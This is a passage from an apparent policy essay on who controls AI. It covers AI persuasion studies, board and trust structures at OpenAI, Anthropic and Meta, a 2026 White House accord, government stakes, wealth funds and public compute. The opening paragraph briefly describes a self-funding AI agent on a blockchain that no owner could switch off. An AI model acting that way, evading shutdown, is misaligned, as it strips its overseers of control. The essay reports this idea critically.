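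One of his examples is an AI agent that controls its own money and runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. No single owner could switch the agent off. He also expects governments to become less able to regulate AI as they come to depend on it for policing, defence and administration.

Veitch's argument about legal categories is too strong. A dog isn't a legal person either, but courts can still hold its owner responsible for a bite. The most advanced models run in enormous data centres that belong to identifiable companies, and a government can fine those companies or cut off their electricity. The argument would have more force if capable systems could pay for their own computing and move between owners. His point about dependence is already more plausible, since a government that relies on a company's system has a reason to avoid finding that company at fault.

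### Changing what voters want

Elections could also fail as a check if those in power learned to change voters' minds cheaply. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones, and the elite doesn't know which policy it will want next year.

Suppose that getting its way is worth 4 to the elite, and that changing the opinion of a share *x* of the public costs 100*x*². If 70% of people oppose its policy, the elite has to win over 20% of the public to reach an even split, which costs 4, the most it would be willing to spend. If 55% oppose the policy, the elite has to win over only 5%, which costs 0.25. If AI made persuasion four times cheaper, the elite could win over 40% of the public for 4, enough to bring even 90% opposition down to an even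 split.

The elite may also pay to divide people who currently agree with it. If 70% support today's policy and there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year, leaving opinion alone has an expected cost of 2. At the original cost of persuasion, reducing support to about 63% now costs 0.44 and lowers next year's expected cost to 0.89, for a total of 1.33. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull", because the elite either moves opinion towards an even split or leaves it alone. People would still vote, but the elite could decide every result by paying a little to change opinion slightly.

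This result changes if two opposed elites take turns in power. An evenly divided public is then also easy for the opponent to win back, so each elite may try to build a large majority that would be expensive to reverse. Divided elites don't necessarily give voters more control, since both are still trying to manufacture voters' opinions. The model assumes that persuasion works and that only money limits how much of it elites can buy, so it doesn't show how likely any of this is.

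*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found in experiments that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are important evidence because people can say they have changed their minds without acting on it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier study of about 77,000 people in Britain, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

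Unlike participants in an experiment, who have agreed to pay attention, voters can close a chat window or ignore an advertisement, and they also hear from the other side. In 2026 Texans rejected Paxton after campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars to elect him, and most voters disliked AI despite the industry's efforts to promote it. But those campaigns had to buy most of their access to voters, whereas about a billion people already choose to talk to OpenAI's models.

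## Companies are not states: where the comparison fails

OpenAI is not a government, though about a billion people use its products, more than live under any government except those of India and China. Theories about kings and parliaments apply to AI companies only where companies resemble states, and political theorists disagree about how alike they are.

### Firms as governments

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. Most workplaces have a government by this definition, because a manager can tell employees when to eat and what to wear, and can dismiss those who refuse. Anderson calls such a government private when the people under it have no right to a say in its decisions.

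*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016), by Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras, argues that if people deserve a vote in a state because it makes binding decisions about their lives, workers deserve a vote in their firm for the same reason. To the objection that shareholders own the firm, Landemore and Ferreras answer that shareholders own shares, and that owning shares doesn't by itself justify ruling over the people who work there. Ferreras has separately proposed that companies have two chambers, one for investors and one for workers, and that major decisions need a majority in both.

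The law lets a corporation own property in its own name, outlive its founders and shield its investors from its debts. David Ciepley argues in *Beyond Public and Private* (2013) that private contracts alone could not produce this combination, so every corporation depends on a grant of authority from the state. The public may therefore attach conditions to the grant, whether or not a corporation otherwise resembles a government.

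Ciepley's argument is the most useful of the three for AI, because the other two mainly concern employees. If Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees elected half of a two-chamber parliament, control of the company would spread from a handful of founders to a few thousand engineers and managers, many of them rich. The people who use its models or lose work to them would still have no vote.

### Whether a customer can leave

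The usual objection is that people can leave a firm. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more authority over an employee than a shopper has over a grocer, since either side can stop dealing with the other. Anderson replies that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

The objection applies better to customers than to workers, since most people can change chatbots more easily than jobs. It is weaker for a business that has built its work around one AI supplier. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million a year for a model that handles its claims. Switching suppliers would cost it $600,000, because it would have to rewrite its instructions, test the new system and tolerate more errors for a while. If the insurer plans three years ahead, its supplier can raise the annual price by almost $200,000 before switching would save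 the insurer money.

That limit rises with the cost of moving. The political scientist Allison Stanger points out in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) that users cannot take the history and corrections they have built up in one company's system to a competitor. If rebuilding them brought the insurer's moving cost to $1.5 million, the supplier could charge almost $500,000 a year extra. Stanger wants people to have a right to take this material with them, as they can take a phone number to a new network. In the example, that right would save the insurer up to $300,000 a year but give it no influence over what the supplier builds next.

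The supplier can also refuse to sell. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. A bank outside that group could not get an equally good model by threatening to switch suppliers. Carvalho expects that AI companies could eventually harm firms they dislike by cutting them off, and could do to whole countries what a national strike does now. The supplier would lose much less than the customer. The insurer's $1 million is about 0.0015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but without the model, the insurer could not process claims.

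The right to leave protects customers from high prices and bad service, as long as several suppliers are about equally good and willing to sell. Open models a few months behind the best closed ones also limit how badly a supplier can treat customers. But switching suppliers doesn't give customers any more say in a supplier's decisions.

### No citizens, and a state above

A company has no citizens, so it isn't obvious who should vote if it held an election. Employees, users, people who live beside data centres and writers whose books trained the models all have a claim. Most of them also live outside the company's home country. Even if every American used OpenAI's products, about two-thirds of its users would be foreigners who can't vote in American elections. This weakens public checks on AI companies, especially for people outside the few markets too large for those companies to abandon.

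Stanger compares today's AI companies with the East India Company, a private firm that collected taxes, raised armies and ran courts for millions of people in eighteenth-century India. Britain's Parliament could restrain the company, and from 1793 renewed its charter about every twenty years on steadily stricter terms. But the Indians it governed had no vote in Parliament, and they still had none after the British government took over in 1858, following a large rebellion in India. A company's home state can therefore control it without giving the people most affected a say.

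Model weights also differ from the land that rebels and reformers have fought over because they can be copied. A government that seizes a company's weights can't be sure there isn't another copy abroad. The owner can delete the company's files before officials arrive and lose nothing if a backup exists. This makes it harder for the public to take exclusive control of a model than of land.

Deletion can also help the public, though, because a court or regulator can order it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Landowners never faced this remedy, because land cannot be deleted. The remedy works only while the company controls every copy, so it fails once someone has published the weights.

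Every company is subject to a state, and this difference strengthens the public's position the most. In the revolt model, the poor can take what the rich own only by destroying part of the economy, but voters who want to restrain a company can elect a legislature that licenses, taxes, splits or buys it. The American government broke Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911.

Using these powers can still be expensive, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. At its offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, which is more than a quarter of what the federal government collects in a year. Unlike rebels who seize a state, taxpayers would have to pay for what they took, so nationalisation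 would transfer control but leave most of the wealth with the old owners. A licence that forbids certain uses of a model costs far less and may achieve more of what voters want.

Whether officials would write such a licence depends on what else they want from the company. Carvalho describes how governments that fear foreign rivals might exempt AI companies from ordinary law, let them absorb much of the economy and finally bring them into the security services as partners.

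The American government has moved some way in this direction. Stanger describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme in which AI companies give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The National Security Agency chooses the models through a classified process. In August officials privately sent the detailed terms to a handful of companies, and don't plan to publish them. Early access helps officials learn what a model can do before its release. But partnership weakens the public check, because voters can't judge whether the government is overseeing the companies or helping them when they don't know what it has asked for.

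AI companies can also act faster than voters. Anthropic restricted its model in April, the president responded in June, and companies had the terms in August, all before the congressional elections in November. An election can change the rules for the next model, but it can't recall weights already published. Voters don't decide whether each new drug is safe either. In most countries, they elect legislators who require drug makers to get a regulator's approval before selling a drug. Speed weakens the public check mainly where no such law exists, and neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI requires approval before release.

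### Who can remove the people in charge

Law leaves most decisions about AI to the people who control the companies, so the companies' internal rules matter too. A company's charter could give someone independent the power to refuse. The table shows how three companies choose their boards. OpenAI's row describes the terms of its October 2025 restructuring.

| | Who appoints the board | Who can remove directors | Who can change these rules | What a stock-market listing changes |
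|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Shareholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Zuckerberg, through his votes | The board and shareholders, so Zuckerberg can block any change | Investors have been able to buy shares since 2012 but cannot outvote him |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose board picks its own members | The Foundation | The Foundation has to agree to give up its powers, and state attorneys general get advance notice of major changes | A listing would bring in public investors but would not in itself give them a say over directors |
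| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the rest | The trust and the founders, each for their own directors, with a complication over one seat | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Public investors share 49.9% of the ordinary vote |

Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. He owns roughly 13.5% of the company's shares, which gives him about 61% of the votes, and his ten-vote shares have no expiry date. In 2019, about two-thirds of the votes from outside shareholders supported replacing him as chairman, but the proposal failed.

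Legal action from outside the company has made Meta pay more than its shareholders could. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta for years resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle complaints about the same issue.

Elected officials did much to shape OpenAI's rules. The company began as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged its restructuring in 2025, and they negotiated conditions before letting it go ahead. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the new company. When deciding on safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.

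These conditions are harder for OpenAI to abolish than most company promises, because it cannot dismiss an attorney general. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, which gives the public a limited connection to the company's charter. The Foundation is the weak point, because nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect and would have to overrule their own decisions. The staff revolt of 2023 also showed that a board with formal authority over OpenAI may be unable to use it.

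### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has the most elaborate rules of the three, and its stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 has made them easier to examine. Power rests mainly on two special shares that earn no money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds one. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that this share elects four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

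Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the founders' share, so any four can decide (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic therefore depends less on one person than Meta does, although the seven have worked together for years and two are siblings.

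The trust's majority on the board may be less secure than it looks. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of news reports, the trust nominates the director for one of its four seats, but a board committee must approve that director's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control that committee. Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports. If HeadTopics is right, the trust can count on only three of the seven directors when it disagrees with the founders.

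A vacancy has already shown how much one seat matters. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood in early October. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him, which left three directors on each side. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. For more than four months, the trust lacked the majority the rules allowed it.

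The trustees choose their own successors, and nobody outside has a vote. The current four are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They may well be good judges of the public interest, but the public cannot replace them. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to act through the directors they elect.

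The people whom the trust supervises can also overrule it. After reading the share terms, Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can do this if employees support them. Employees get special shares for such votes, almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity. Staff who give money away may side with the trust in a dispute about safety, but they are still insiders. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described the power to change it as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. A trust that nobody could correct would have its own dangers, but Anthropic could have given that power to a court or a public official instead.

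The founders' share will eventually disappear. If fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the share without payment, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Until then, the founders could keep most of their power for decades, since most of them are young enough to stay. Once the share is cancelled, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing a majority of directors by election will normally take at least two annual votes. This makes it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the company quickly, or for anyone else to change its direction.

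### What going public gives the public

A stock market listing gives investors a share in the returns and makes the company disclose far more. In early October, loops complained that the trust's founding agreement was secret and that even its powers were hard to establish. Three weeks later, anyone could read a long description of Anthropic's governance. This helps people learn what those in control are doing, but a company discloses what investors need to know, which may not include much about how it tests a dangerous model.

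Investors gain little power. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors who make money without votes have little reason to insist on them. It's also unclear whether the public should want them to, since shareholders with a majority at Anthropic might use it to demand faster releases.

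Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profits against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Going public also makes it easier for shareholders to sue over that balance. In Delaware, they normally need to own 2% of the company between them, which for Anthropic would have meant shares worth about $22 billion at the offering price. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, or about 24,000 shares at $83 each. A small pension fund or a well-funded campaign group could afford that.

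Shareholders who sued under this duty would probably struggle to win, because Delaware courts give directors wide discretion over how to balance these interests, and a benefit to humanity is harder to measure than profit. A person who loses a job to Anthropic's models but owns no shares can't sue under this duty. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell quoted by HeadTopics, says the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive. Anthropic's directors would then be allowed to choose the public benefit, and a trust might encourage them to, but the public has no way to make them.

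### A promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on the safety of advanced models. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge of fixing problems.

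The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Google and Meta signed it.

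The accord gives the public hardly any power of its own. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so people outside the company may never learn what they found. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, which leaves each company free to choose lenient ones. Companies face no penalty under the accord for breaking their promises, and they can withdraw at any time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

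An independent committee may also be no more independent than the board it is drawn from. The trust had elected both members of Anthropic's safety committee in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, to the board. At Meta, every director on such a committee would owe the seat to Zuckerberg's votes. The same promise therefore means different things at different companies, depending on their charters, which the accord does not change.

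Meta has tried voluntary limits before. In 2020 it set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and eventually committed more than $200 million to it. Stanger recounts that in January 2025 Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting or even warning the board. The board could still rule on individual posts, but only under the new rules. Stanger concludes that when a company creates its own overseer, it also decides what the overseer may review.

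The accord may still have some effect. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can charge a company with deception for breaking a public promise. But the accord's promises are vague, and the commission answers in practice to a president who signed it. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to write industry standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This would let the companies write the first draft of any law, but they would find it hard to tell Congress that outside audits are impossible after promising to have them.

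In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger check, a standards body modeled on FINRA, which the American securities industry funds to supervise its own brokers. Developers would submit models for testing, and eventually a model would have to pass before it could be released in the United States. Stanger objects that this repeats the mistake of the Oversight Board, because the companies would again be supervising themselves. The comparison is unfair to FINRA in one respect, because American law requires most brokers to join it and a government agency has to approve its rules, so a broker who dislikes a decision can't abolish the body that made it. A standards body with the same legal backing would be a real check, though Stanger is right that it would test the models without changing who owns them.

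### When the government holds the models

If the American government took over the leading AI developers, or built better models of its own and kept them to itself, most of the differences between AI companies and states would disappear. The controller would have citizens, police and an army, and no higher authority could license it or break it up. Theories about why rulers share power, including their warnings, would apply to it directly.

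A government takeover would also put both sides of an existing check under one decision-maker. Today, a government can fine a company that endangers the public, and a company can refuse to help a government that wants to abuse its models. If the models earned a large income, the government would depend less on taxpayers, and if they did the work of officials and police, it would depend less on people who might refuse an order. As with oil income, established democracies would be better able to withstand this than autocracies, because they would start with free elections and independent courts.

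Stanger likens the American early-access scheme to China's, in which a state agency reviews models before release and privately negotiates terms with a few favoured companies. The secrecy is similar, but American companies can still decline to take part, and American voters can replace the president who runs the scheme. Both safeguards would weaken if the government owned the models, because no company would be left to decline and a president who wanted to stay in office would have much better tools for doing so.

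The US government has had a monopoly on a decisive technology before. The army built the first atomic bombs in secret, and most members of Congress didn't know about them. In 1946 Congress moved the programme to a civilian commission and set up a joint committee of its own members to oversee it. Voters never got a direct say over nuclear weapons, but elected officials outside the executive branch gained access to the secrets and control of the budget.

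Congress could do the same for government-held AI, but it would need to go further, because a president might be able to use a model, unlike an atomic bomb, to draft regulations, read citizens' messages or replace tax office staff who have walked out. Legislators would need to know before a crisis which orders such a model accepts and from whom. Congress could also require the executive to get approval from a second institution, such as a court, before using the model against people at home. Both rules would have to be in place before the government took over the models, while it still needed the companies' cooperation and Congress's money to get them.

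## Giving the public a share of AI wealth and computing capacity

Governments can give the public part of what AI companies own without taking over the companies. They can tax the companies and send people the money, hold some of the companies' shares, or buy computers for people outside the industry to use. Developers can also promise to share their profits or publish their model weights. These options differ in whether people get control as well as income, and in who can take away what people receive.

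| Instrument | Income for the public | Control over AI | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax with a cash payment | Yes | None | Any later legislature |
| Public fund of AI shares | Yes, from dividends or sales of shares | Only if the shares carry votes | A later legislature, unless a constitution protects the fund |
| Pledge of extraordinary profits | Only if profits become enormous | None | The company, unless somebody can sue to enforce the pledge |
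| Publicly owned compute | None directly | Over what runs on the public machines | The legislature, at the next budget |
| Open-weight models | None directly | Over each user's own copy | Nobody for published weights, the developer for the next model |

### What a dividend would pay

Taxing AI wealth would not require a new institution. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei suggested taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could fund a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. A public fund would instead own shares, spreading ownership more widely. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the richest 10% of Americans now own 93% of all shares.

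A fund that owned 10% of AI companies together worth $5 trillion would hold $500 billion in shares. If it paid out 4% of that each year, it would distribute $20 billion, or about $59 to each of 340 million people.

A 10% tax on $200 billion of profits would raise the same amount. But if a government stopped the payments, the fund would still own its shares and a later government could resume paying, whereas a repealed tax would leave no assets.

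Neither payment comes close to a living income. Paying everyone $16,000 a year, roughly the American poverty line for one person, would cost $5.4 trillion a year, about as much as the federal government now collects. The table shows how valuable the companies would have to become, again assuming a 4% payout.

| Public stake | Yearly payment per person if the companies are worth $5 trillion | Company value needed to pay $16,000 each | Growth needed |
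|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $29 | $2,720 trillion | 544 times |
| 10% | $59 | $1,360 trillion | 272 times |
| 50% | $294 | $272 trillion | 54 times |
| 100% | $588 | $136 trillion | 27 times |

A fund with a 10% stake could replace wages only if the companies were worth more than ten times what the whole world now produces in a year. Reaching that value would take 59 years if it grew 10% a year faster than prices, or 21 years at 30%. It would also require a far larger economy, so for now a fund could only add to wages.

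### From 5% to 50%

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund but does not specify where the money would come from. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and a critic in Tech Policy Press described it as marketing presented as policy. Gardels recalls that Sam Altman had earlier suggested a specific source, an annual tax on large companies of 2.5% of their market value, paid in shares. A fund that kept all the shares would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28.

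Altman's more recent idea is much smaller. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake, an amount his older tax would have reached in about two years. The talks were very preliminary. Altman wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5% of six leading companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, would be worth about $800 billion. A 4% payout would give each American $94 a year.

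Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June 2026. It would make AI companies with annual sales above $200 million hand over half of their stock in a one-time tax. His office values the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The American Action Forum explains that companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to give the public half. It would lose no cash, but its existing owners' stake would be halved.

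Sanders expects a first payment of about $1,000 per person, which matches an annual payout of 5% from a $7 trillion fund. The cash would be hard to find because his bill forbids the fund to sell shares. The money would have to come from dividends, which a company pays to all its shareholders. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price, and its annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A 5% dividend would cost it $55 billion, about two-thirds of that revenue, and Anthropic doesn't yet make a profit under standard accounting rules.

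The control the bill offers is more realistic than the dividend. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could try to block decisions that harm the public, such as ones that would eliminate many jobs. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Half of the votes can block a shareholder resolution, but directors and managers make most decisions about models, so the board seats the bill would also give the government may matter more. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

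Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. But unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto it.

### A government that profits from AI

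Trump has been buying stakes in companies without waiting for Congress. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes that count from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and reports that Trump has considered adding Nvidia. But Cato's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* reports that the government had completed 15 of the 41 deals and part of another four, and had only announced the other 22. These stakes don't pay citizens a dividend, and no law creates a fund to hold them.

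A stake also gives the government a reason to regulate the company less strictly. Suppose it owns 5% of a developer worth $1.25 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in its latest funding round. A safety rule that lowered the company's value by 10% would cost the government $6.25 billion. With a 50% stake, the government would have much more power to stop a dangerous model, but the same rule would cost it $62.5 billion.

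Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want public investment partly as insurance against regulation. Tom's Hardware reports that Altman floated the 5% stake only days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The timing does not prove his motive, but owning OpenAI shares would have given the government a financial reason to allow the release.

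A government can avoid most of this conflict by taking control rights that bring in hardly any income. In 2025 the United States obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. That September, the company planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but it dropped the plan after the administration invoked its powers. A golden share in an AI company could give the government a veto over the release of a model. But the president would hold that veto, and voters could influence its use only by replacing the president.

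### Alaska and the dividend people could not defend

Alaska has paid residents a dividend from a public fund, the Permanent Fund, every year since 1982. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of oil royalties and similar income to go into the fund, and legislators cannot spend the principal unless voters amend the constitution. The dividend has weaker protection because it comes from an ordinary statute.

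Voters have defended the money. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. But after oil prices collapsed and left the state with a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, so each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously that legislators must approve the dividend each year like other spending, and that the governor may veto it. Walker, trailing in the polls, dropped his re-election campaign in 2018. Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay full dividends and return the money withheld since 2016.

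Even after that victory, legislators in most years paid less than the statutory formula called for, because paying the full amount would have required deep cuts to services or new taxes in a state without an income tax. In 2025 each Alaskan received $1,000, when the formula would have given about $3,800.

Alaskans have therefore protected the fund's principal and some annual payment, but not the size of that payment. They could punish the governor who cut it, but many also wanted well-funded schools and no income tax. Recipients of an AI dividend would face similar choices, and a company could offer to keep the dividend going in exchange for a lower tax.

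### Norway's fund without a dividend

Norway's fund contributes to the national budget and pays no individual dividend. Under a guideline adopted in 2001 and tightened in 2017, governments aim to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year on average. Parliament can depart from the guideline and did during the pandemic, but successive governments have let the fund grow. It now holds about $2.2 trillion, and Hill and Menke note that its returns contribute more to the budget than oil profits do.

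Norway's fund holds about $390,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people, close to the $400,000 needed to pay each person $16,000 a year at 4%. Norway built the fund by saving oil income for thirty years, and its population is very small. A fund of the same size per person would cost the United States more than $130 trillion.

Norway's experience suggests that a stable democracy can protect a public wealth fund without paying citizens a dividend. But Norway was already a well-run democracy when it found oil, so a dividend could still be useful elsewhere. In a country where people distrust the government, an annual dividend might give more of them a reason to watch the fund.

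The fund can also vote as a shareholder, but Norway's dependence on technology shares has made it more cautious about using the fund's power. The fund's ethical rules can require it to sell its shares in companies that contribute to serious abuses. In November 2025 parliament paused such sales while the government reviewed the rules, after finance minister Jens Stoltenberg warned that they might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Norway worried about losing three of the thousands of companies in its fund, so the managers of a fund that owned only AI companies would find it even harder to act against those companies' interests.

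A diversified fund would at least provide steadier income. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fully diluted value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading and closed at $1.8 trillion. A 10% stake would have lost about $20 billion in a few hours, as much as the hypothetical fund pays out in a year. But diversifying would also leave the public with fewer votes in AI companies, and so less influence over AI.

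### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise, before they know which of them will earn extraordinary profits, to give away part of any they earn. A company far from earning such profits gives up little by signing, and it may gain goodwill from employees and governments.

The paper bases what a company owes on its profits as a share of world output. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, a company starts to owe money when its profits pass $120 billion. A company that earned $1.2 trillion would owe about $11 billion, and one that earned $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion, or roughly $30 for each person on Earth.

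No leading AI developer has publicly adopted the clause. The closest comparison is from 2019, when OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. Its nonprofit foundation instead received a stake of about 26% in the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

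The foundation immediately gained something valuable, whereas the cap might never have paid it anything. But if OpenAI became enormously profitable, the nonprofit would have received almost all of the profit above the cap, and most of that will now go to other shareholders. OpenAI changed the promise before it became expensive, as the theory of broken promises predicts. A windfall pledge would be harder to escape if it named a recipient that had the right to sue and did not depend on the company.

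### Computers the public owns

A share of profits doesn't help a university test a model it cannot afford to run. Marciniak argues that researchers should be able to test models without depending on the companies they are evaluating. The United States and the European Union both offer researchers computing time, but far less than the leading companies have.

| | Capacity | Money | Who gets to use it |
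|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | A few thousand H100 equivalents at its launch in 2024 | Up to $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre | American researchers and educators whose proposals pass review |
| EU AI factories | 19 sites, of which the largest has about 24,000 chips comparable to the H100 | About €10 billion from the EU and member states, 2021–2027 | Start-ups, small companies and researchers, mostly free of charge |
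| Anthropic | About 1.19 million H100 equivalents in December 2025 | $70 billion committed for the next 12 months | Anthropic and its customers |

At the rate reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic will spend $35 million about every four and a half hours. It has committed a total of $900 billion to computing power and infrastructure. In 2023, a federal task force recommended that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on the research resource, but Congress did not fund that plan, and the pilot has depended on computing time that federal agencies and companies contribute.

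The rules for sharing capacity also limit what people can do with it. An American researcher submits a short proposal and usually receives resources for up to a year. In Europe, a small company can get up to 50,000 hours of chip time through a simplified application and has to compete for more. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, more than 600 times as much. So these programmes let outsiders test and adapt models, but few outsiders could use them to build a model that competes with the best.

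The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In the United States, new capacity for researchers is coming largely from companies. In October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD joined a federal science programme called the Genesis Mission, committing more than $1 billion between them. *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) describes a platform called National Compute that will offer researchers $100 million in computing credits. If an H100 chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the credits would pay for about 4,600 of them for a year, or 0.4% of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

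Computing credits give researchers access without giving the public ownership, and Marciniak warns that they can steer research towards topics that suit the provider's platform. A researcher who expects to need more credits next year may also hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the provider. Publicly owned machines avoid that dependence but need continual funding. If a hostile legislature stopped paying for new chips, the machines would be obsolete within a few years.

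Someone also has to decide who can use public compute. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that public compute takes the power to exclude people away from investors and gives it to whoever writes the allocation rules. Citizens can at least change those rules through elections, which they cannot do with Anthropic's rules.

### What open weights give away

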